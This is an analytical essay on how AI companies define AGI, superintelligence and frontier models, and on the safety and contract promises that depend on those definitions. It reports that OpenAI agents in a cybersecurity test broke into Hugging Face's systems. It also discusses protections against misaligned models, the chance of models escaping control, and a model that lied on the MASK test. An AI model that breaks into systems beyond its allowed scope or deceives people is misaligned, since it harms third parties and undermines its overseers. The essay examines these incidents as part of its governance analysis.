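Anyone who can examine a weapon can usually tell whether an operator can stop it. Judging whether a machine is AGI is harder because it means comparing the machine with people at a great many tasks, and researchers haven't agreed on which tasks, which people, or how to add up the results. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, says there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

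A promise that takes effect at AGI depends on somebody announcing that AGI has arrived or is close. OpenAI used almost the same definition of AGI in a promise to the public and in a contract with Microsoft. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in how AGI was defined. The two companies rewrote that part of the contract more than once before dropping it, but OpenAI did not change the public promise.

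### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published a Charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to later agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

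Few companies would offer to stop competing just as a rival was about to win. This would be a substantive pledge if anyone could hold OpenAI to it, but nearly every phrase offers a way out:

| Phrase | Open question | A reading that lets OpenAI carry on |
|---|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | Whose values, and how closely aligned? | The rival has different ideas about who should control AGI |
| "safety-conscious" | Are stated intentions enough? | The rival's precautions are weaker than OpenAI's |
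| "project" | Does a large commercial company count? | The rival is a business, not a project |
| "comes close to building AGI" | Close in time or in ability? | The rival's models still do too little of the world's work |
| "before we do" | What if the two are level? | OpenAI is at least as close |
| "stop competing" | In research, training or sales? | OpenAI cancels one training run and keeps selling |
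| "start assisting" | With staff, money or computers? | OpenAI sends some advice |
| "typical", "might be" | Does the two-year test apply at all? | This case isn't typical |

Some of these readings are strained, but the Charter rules out none of them.

"Success" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the rival builds AGI within two years, or that it does so before OpenAI. Suppose the two are equally far along, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. The condition holds under the first meaning, because 60 percent is better than even. It fails under the second, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 percent, and the rival comes first in only half of those cases, or 42 percent. An evenly matched rival can never meet the condition under the second meaning, however close to AGI it gets, because its chance of being first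 can't exceed one half. The leading American companies are so close together that the promise might never take effect under this meaning.

OpenAI had decent reasons for loose wording in 2018. Nobody knew who might come close to AGI or what help they would need, and even a rough threshold of better-than-even odds within two years is more specific than most such promises. But OpenAI didn't sharpen the terms as real systems arrived. Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. Meanwhile, OpenAI took credit for the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), listing the clause among its attempts to align its incentives with a good outcome.

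In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention the promise (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may well be right, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact. The new principles commit OpenAI to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but readers can't tell from them whether it has withdrawn the promise.

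### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI had built AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter's definition is the same except that it uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might count as AGI together, while the contract seems to require a single system that can do most of the work.

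| Version | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides | Its rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | The systems must also be able to earn about $100 billion in profits | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods, but not its rights to models and products |
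| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The first version favoured OpenAI, which alone could decide when it had reached AGI. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) explains that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early because of one impressive model. In 2019 the danger seemed remote, and Reuters' early 2026 column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that the concession was probably easy to make.

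The profit test protected Microsoft. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that this was in addition to the requirement to outperform people, and that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. The test is an odd description of intelligence, since a machine that cured diseases for free would fail it. It is also less exact than the dollar figure suggests, because the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, and OpenAI might have used a forecast to argue that they had it before earning the money.

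In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft gained most from this change. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. In return, Microsoft consented to a corporate restructuring that OpenAI needed to raise capital.

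The panel addressed the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI had a financial reason to do so, because it was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue and the payments would largely stop at AGI. If OpenAI took in $40 billion a year, for example, it would pay Microsoft roughly $670 million for every month before AGI. But the panel did little about the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI too late or not at all, because the panel's work began only after a declaration. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* also criticized the companies for not publishing the panel's members or criteria. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the new contract had more delegation than the old one but, as far as the public could see, no more precision.

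Late in 2025, Altman remarked on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. The contract with Microsoft continued as before. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced funding from new investors and a partnership with Amazon, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft. According to OpenAI (2026), the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same. The statement reassured Microsoft's shareholders that the new funding hadn't diluted the company's rights, and it let OpenAI take the money without a dispute, but it did not include the definition.

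Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, both concluded that the clause had ended. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. Microsoft is now owed these payments whatever OpenAI builds and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, but it gave up its exclusive licence. OpenAI gained the cap and the right to sell through any cloud provider, but it can no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI.

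Other industries have abandoned vague triggers for similar reasons. The Reuters column compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster such as a big enough hurricane strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what a bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs likewise promise extra payments if the regulator approves the drug by a certain date, rather than if it proves "effective".

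OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the arrival of AGI, which was uncertain but coming closer. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had stopped making deals that end at AGI because AGI was now a "near-term thing". OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to go public, and investors dislike a company whose largest obligations depend on how a word is defined. A fixed date solved these problems for a revenue agreement, but it wouldn't work in a safety promise, because a model doesn't become dangerous or safe at the end of 2030. The Charter would need a measurement that outsiders can check and that rises with the danger. Microsoft could insist on better terms before signing, but nobody could do that for the Charter.

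### One generation of models, several verdicts

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society noted, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

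Under the Charter's definition, the answer is probably still no. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates a task by how long it takes a person, and in its original measurements the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

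Reliability matters too, because few employers want work that is wrong half the time. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. It also describes a San Francisco shop, run by an AI alone, that lost $62,000 in four months, partly because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave carelessly. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) found no public evidence that Astra was superior at most economically valuable work, and settled on the label "Proto-AGI".

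Even perfect test results wouldn't settle whether an AI is AGI, because people can count "most economically valuable work" in different ways. Imagine an economy in which 55 percent of wages go to desk work and 45 percent to physical work. An AI that beats people at four-fifths of the desk work and none of the physical work outperforms them at 44 percent of all work, so it isn't AGI. If only desk work counts, the figure is 80 percent and the same AI is AGI. Nolan's article paraphrases OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as or better than a person. That version is easier to satisfy because it leaves out physical work and only requires the AI to match people.

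A second definition compares the machine with a person instead of an economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on ten areas of ability from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each area is worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra seems to have the same gap. Huxiu reports that it invents its own notation for unfamiliar problems, then discards it after the task and can't build on it later. If that is right, Astra couldn't score 100 percent either, however good it is at mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weights are discretionary. Changing them would affect how close a model seems to AGI, but not whether it has reached 100 percent.

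François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzles, instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the third version of his test, ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore an unfamiliar game-like environment and work out its goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. A promise that took effect at 90 percent would have been triggered with the adapter but not with the standard software, so it would have had to specify which to use. The organisers also warn that even a perfect score shouldn't count as proof of AGI.

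A fourth view is that AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that large language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas contrasted the early language models, which were general but barely articulate, with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another longtime AI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, found that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this as a criticism, but a system that does the same work faster has arguably outperformed him under the Charter's definition.

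| Definition | Have the leading models of late 2026 reached it? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | Whether physical work counts, and how reliable the work must be |
| Reported profit test | Not shown | Whose profit forecast to believe |
| Adult-level abilities in ten areas | Apparently not | Long-term memory |
| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI-3) | Arguably | The software around the model |
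| Generality through language | Yes, since about 2023 | Whether command of language amounts to general ability |

People who agree about everything a model does can still disagree about whether it is AGI if they define the term differently. A company that had promised not to release AGI without outside approval could thus have broken that promise in 2023 under one definition and be far from breaking it under another. Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because its arrival would end the debate, but that would follow only if everyone used the same definition.

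It is also unclear which model to test. According to AGI Society, within days of Astra's launch OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. A promise about *building* AGI has to cover the internal model, which outsiders can't examine.

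### Promises about superintelligence

As "AGI" has lost its usefulness, companies and campaigners have turned to "superintelligence", which usually means a more distant AI that is far better than people rather than equal to them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most of them weren't in a position to build such a system, so the statement is mainly a demand that others stop.

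Both conditions are vague. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many can dissent from a broad consensus, or whether an opinion poll is enough to show public buy-in or a vote is necessary. But this vagueness has the opposite effect from the Charter's. OpenAI's promise takes effect only when its conditions are met, so doubt about them leaves the company free to compete. Doubt would instead prolong the proposed prohibition, which applies until its conditions are met. This assumes that somebody other than the developers decides when to lift it, since a company that could declare a scientific consensus by itself would be as free as before.

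At least for now, "superintelligence" is a clearer threshold than "AGI". The statement describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. METR's results on philosophical arguments and test design suggest that public models do not meet this definition, and few people would argue otherwise. The word "develop" is harder to apply, because a company develops a system before anyone knows how capable it will be. A ban on development therefore has to apply to work that is likely to produce superintelligence, and a developer can always dispute that likelihood. Altman has used "superintelligence" differently, to describe systems that do things people can't, or that do a job such as US president better than a person would.

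Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, days after its new contract with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI independently. The next month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said Microsoft would not continue developing a system that had the potential to run away from people. How far this promise restricts Microsoft's new freedom depends on what "potential" means. The word could cover many systems, perhaps any model capable of copying itself to another computer, or none if Microsoft is confident in its safeguards, and Microsoft makes that judgement itself.

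OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should *deploy* superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. That wording allows a company to build such a system and use it for research, where an uncontrollable system might first cause harm. Altman's principles of April 2026 come closer to a promise about building. He expects "periods" when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This would mean stopping temporarily, but it is a forecast rather than a commitment, and he doesn't say who would decide that such a period had begun. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is firmer in tone, saying that powerful systems "must remain" subject to human control, but it names no consequence if one does not.

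### Whether a ban needs a measure

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the October statement was too vague to turn into policy. Its defenders can fairly reply that many sound rules don't depend on a measurement. Courts, for example, convict people of reckless driving without measuring recklessness. The statement also only asks for a law, and drafters can add definitions once people agree on the aim.

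Precise substitutes have defects too. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, and a developer bound by a limit on that test would prefer to report the lower one. A company can also train a model to score just below the limit while it improves at everything the test leaves out. A general term has no exact limit to stay under, and it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Companies can't easily claim that they don't understand the word "superintelligence", since some have named teams after it and raised money on the prospect of building it. A ban on *pursuing* superintelligence could start by accepting those companies' own descriptions of their work.

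The reply is strongest when the party making the promise intends to stay well away from the line. A parent who tells a child to keep out of deep water doesn't need to specify a depth if the child is happy in the paddling pool. The rule works badly for a child who wants to go as far as it allows, especially in a pool that slopes gently. The leading AI companies are more like the second child, and a general ban would never specify the training run at which they have to stop.

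For AI companies, a general ban on superintelligence needs two additions. The first is a cruder limit that a company would reach before superintelligence and that outsiders can observe, such as the amount of computing used in training. This limit will sometimes stop a harmless model and may miss a dangerous one, so the general ban has to stay in force as well. The second is a body with the authority to decide that a company has gone too far and make it pull back. The October 2025 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for a similar panel, but only OpenAI could summon it, and the companies dropped it six months later.

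## "Frontier" models and the conditions in company safety policies

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use a crude limit of this kind, identifying AI models by how much computing went into training them. In their own promises, companies mostly use the word "frontier" instead, which has no fixed meaning because it compares each model with the best ones at the time.

### A class that moves

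Under the Seoul commitments, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. For example, a signatory might build the most advanced model yet, one that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The commitments would cover that model. Two years later, when the best models are more capable, another signatory could put an equally dangerous model online for anyone to download. The commitments wouldn't cover this one, because it doesn't match the most advanced models of its time.

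Defining "frontier" models as the most capable ones at any given time helps in deciding where to look for new risks, because unfamiliar dangers tend to appear first in those models. The definition also never needs revising, and it doesn't cover small developers. But it is poorly suited to a promise about a known risk, because a model that poses the risk still does so after better models appear and it no longer counts as frontier.

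It is also unclear which models count as frontier models. On a strict reading, a model must match the best in the world, so the developer of the second-best model has promised nothing. It is unclear, too, whether the comparison includes companies' internal models. If it does, Astra may not have been a frontier model even on the day OpenAI released it, because the company already had a more capable internal model.

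Company policies avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't define "frontier model" and gives only two examples, o1 and o3. But it covers any new deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability whose risks OpenAI hasn't addressed in an earlier report, even if a rival has a better model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

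The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This baseline stays the same until Anthropic publishes another analysis, so small improvements will eventually add up to a significant one.

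### What a number gains and loses

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Much like the Seoul text, it defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can impose the same duties for a model below the threshold.

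SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the European figure, and the statute gives no official the power to add a model that falls below it. The statute's main duties, to publish a safety framework and follow it, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

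| Text | Which models it picks out | What moves the line |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Every better model |
| OpenAI's framework | Those that may reach a capability threshold with risks OpenAI hasn't yet addressed | OpenAI's own reports and revisions |
| EU AI Act | Those with capabilities like the most advanced, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Better models, or a new number |
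| SB 53 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A new statute |

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, does 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. It would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in just under six days and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in about 58. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates can estimate the total reasonably well. This is valuable because a promise not to build has to apply before there is a model to test.

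The price of this certainty is coverage. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (4 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁶

That is above both lines. The company then trains a much smaller model, with 50 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. The large model wrote one trillion of those tokens to pass on what it can do, a technique called distillation:

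6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴

The small model is below both thresholds, although it may be nearly as good as its teacher at the task that worries people. Under a recital to the AI Act, the computing used to write synthetic text also counts. At about two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of 8 × 10²⁴, which is still under the European threshold. If the large model had written three trillion of the tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it. The Commission could designate the small model even if it is under the threshold, whereas under SB 53 it isn't a frontier model.

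A fixed compute threshold also excludes increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Anthropic illustrates one of its definitions with a hypothetical year in which training becomes three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and about 4.4 × 10²⁴ two years after that, below the European one. Legislators can lower the threshold, but more and more harmless models will exceed it as computing gets cheaper.

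### One framework, step by step

Safety frameworks try to measure the danger itself. OpenAI's, which dates from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. Each has a "High" threshold, at which OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a model, and a "Critical" one, at which it must have them while it is still developing the model. For cybersecurity, the promise works like this:

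| Step | What the framework requires | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal | How many is "many", and what counts as "hardened" or "novel" |
| Test | Automated tests with preset scores, and deeper study by experts if the advisory group wants it | OpenAI chooses the tests and scores, and the finding also reflects "holistic judgment" |
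| Safeguard | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much is sufficient; OpenAI gives examples but no definitive checklist |
| Decision | The advisory group recommends, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees | All three belong to OpenAI |
| Stop | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | What "development" includes, and when the model reached Critical |

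This is much more definite than a promise to avoid dangerous models. An expert could use evidence to argue about whether a browser is hardened. But the judgments add up, and a company that is a little generous to itself in each one can reach a very different conclusion from a strict reader.

The safeguard is probably the least definite step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI also sets a high threshold for severe harm, defining it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

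Google DeepMind's framework leaves room for judgment at an earlier stage, when the company decides whether to test. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6 percent, against 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the earlier ones applied, and later added that it had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, but a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial.

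Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact in places. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A footnote explains that if effective training normally increases ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9), or two years' progress in one. But Anthropic has to compare the actual rate with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

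Even a precise numerical limit leaves room to dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

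OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists three kinds of safeguard for that level: security controls, protections against misuse by customers, and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, protections against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment protections.

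OpenAI answered in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that every model with High cybersecurity capability needs protections against misalignment before internal use. OpenAI said it meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model lacked that autonomy.

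The phrase wasn't new. The framework's cybersecurity row describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. According to the risk column, a model able to get past OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's protection against every other risk. If that is the danger, a model without such autonomy arguably doesn't need the safeguards.

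But the safeguards column has no such condition. The framework also lets OpenAI make this argument when it reports on its safeguards against a misaligned model, where one of the claims it may rely on is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that weak autonomy was meant to be a reason for the advisory group to find the protections sufficient after examining the evidence, not a reason to skip that step. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The critics have the better reading, though OpenAI's has some basis.

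OpenAI interpreted its own promise and announced that interpretation on the day it released the model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against whoever drafted it, partly to discourage drafters from deciding later what their own terms mean. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch.

OpenAI's reading also depends on a finding about the model's autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card itself reports that US government testers saw the model find new results after "tens of hours of analysis". This doesn't obviously point to a model with little autonomy, though it isn't the same as running a cyberattack unaided.

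OpenAI handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The High rating required protections against misuse, which were ready. A finding of long-range autonomy would have required protections against misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring wasn't yet adequate for a formal report on them. The company may have judged both questions honestly, but both choices about the burden of proof allowed the launch to go ahead.

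SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a dispute over wording raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan reported that the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### What "halt further development" meant

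The stronger promise became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported the suspicion that a model had already reached Critical. OpenAI had predicted in its framework that it would update the text before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on 18 August.

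OpenAI had already concluded on 7 August that a different model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company announced that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

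Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the wording is read. "Halt further development" most naturally means stopping all development, and OpenAI stopped part of it. But the halt lasts only until the company has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It could do that on paper, although another passage requires the safeguards to work during development. The promise also takes effect when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI didn't announce that a model had done so until four days after the large run had resumed. A company that decides when a model has reached Critical can finish its safeguards before making that decision.

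OpenAI did still pause, and it held back some training for longer than two weeks. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It's hard to tell how much of this the framework caused, since a break-in at another company would have alarmed OpenAI even without a framework.

### If a rival is less careful

A company's promise can also let it weaken its safeguards in response to what other companies do. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

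*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found provisions of this general kind in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft and Amazon only hinted at the idea.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy describes its security levels as recommendations and calls them "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. Meta's policy goes furthest in one respect, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this condition means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the catastrophe could happen with the other.

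The companies' reasoning has some merit. If a terrorist can already get help from a model without safeguards, adding them to a second model may protect nobody, and the company that adds them loses customers. OpenAI's conditions seem designed to limit the clause to such cases.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can tell when it is in such a situation. It would have to know how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's hidden safeguards are, and what would happen if it relaxed its own. Criminals may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find that model hard to use, and two models with different strengths can be more useful to them than one. Some risks also grow with the number of models or users. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. Williams and colleagues also find it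 hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor has had more deaths.

Under such a clause, small errors can greatly weaken both companies' safeguards. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 80 points, and each underestimates the other's by 10. The first thinks its rival is at 70 and drops to 71. The second sees 71 as 61 and drops to 62. The first then sees 62 as 52 and drops to 53. Neither company was careless, and each thinks its safeguards are still more protective than the other's. The requirement to confirm rigorously would prevent this if companies could meet it, but Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure even their own safeguards.

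### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known conditional promise of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

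On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version without that commitment. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do in one column, and stricter measures that the whole industry should take in another. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also says that it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough.

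Gallagher quotes a less familiar reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Strict promises generally have this weakness when the promiser judges whether the conditions have been met. The more a developer stands to lose by finding that a model has crossed the line, the more it is tempted to find that the model hasn't. Weakening the consequence relieves the pressure, and so would having someone else make the judgment.

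Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken promise, and that some of them now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

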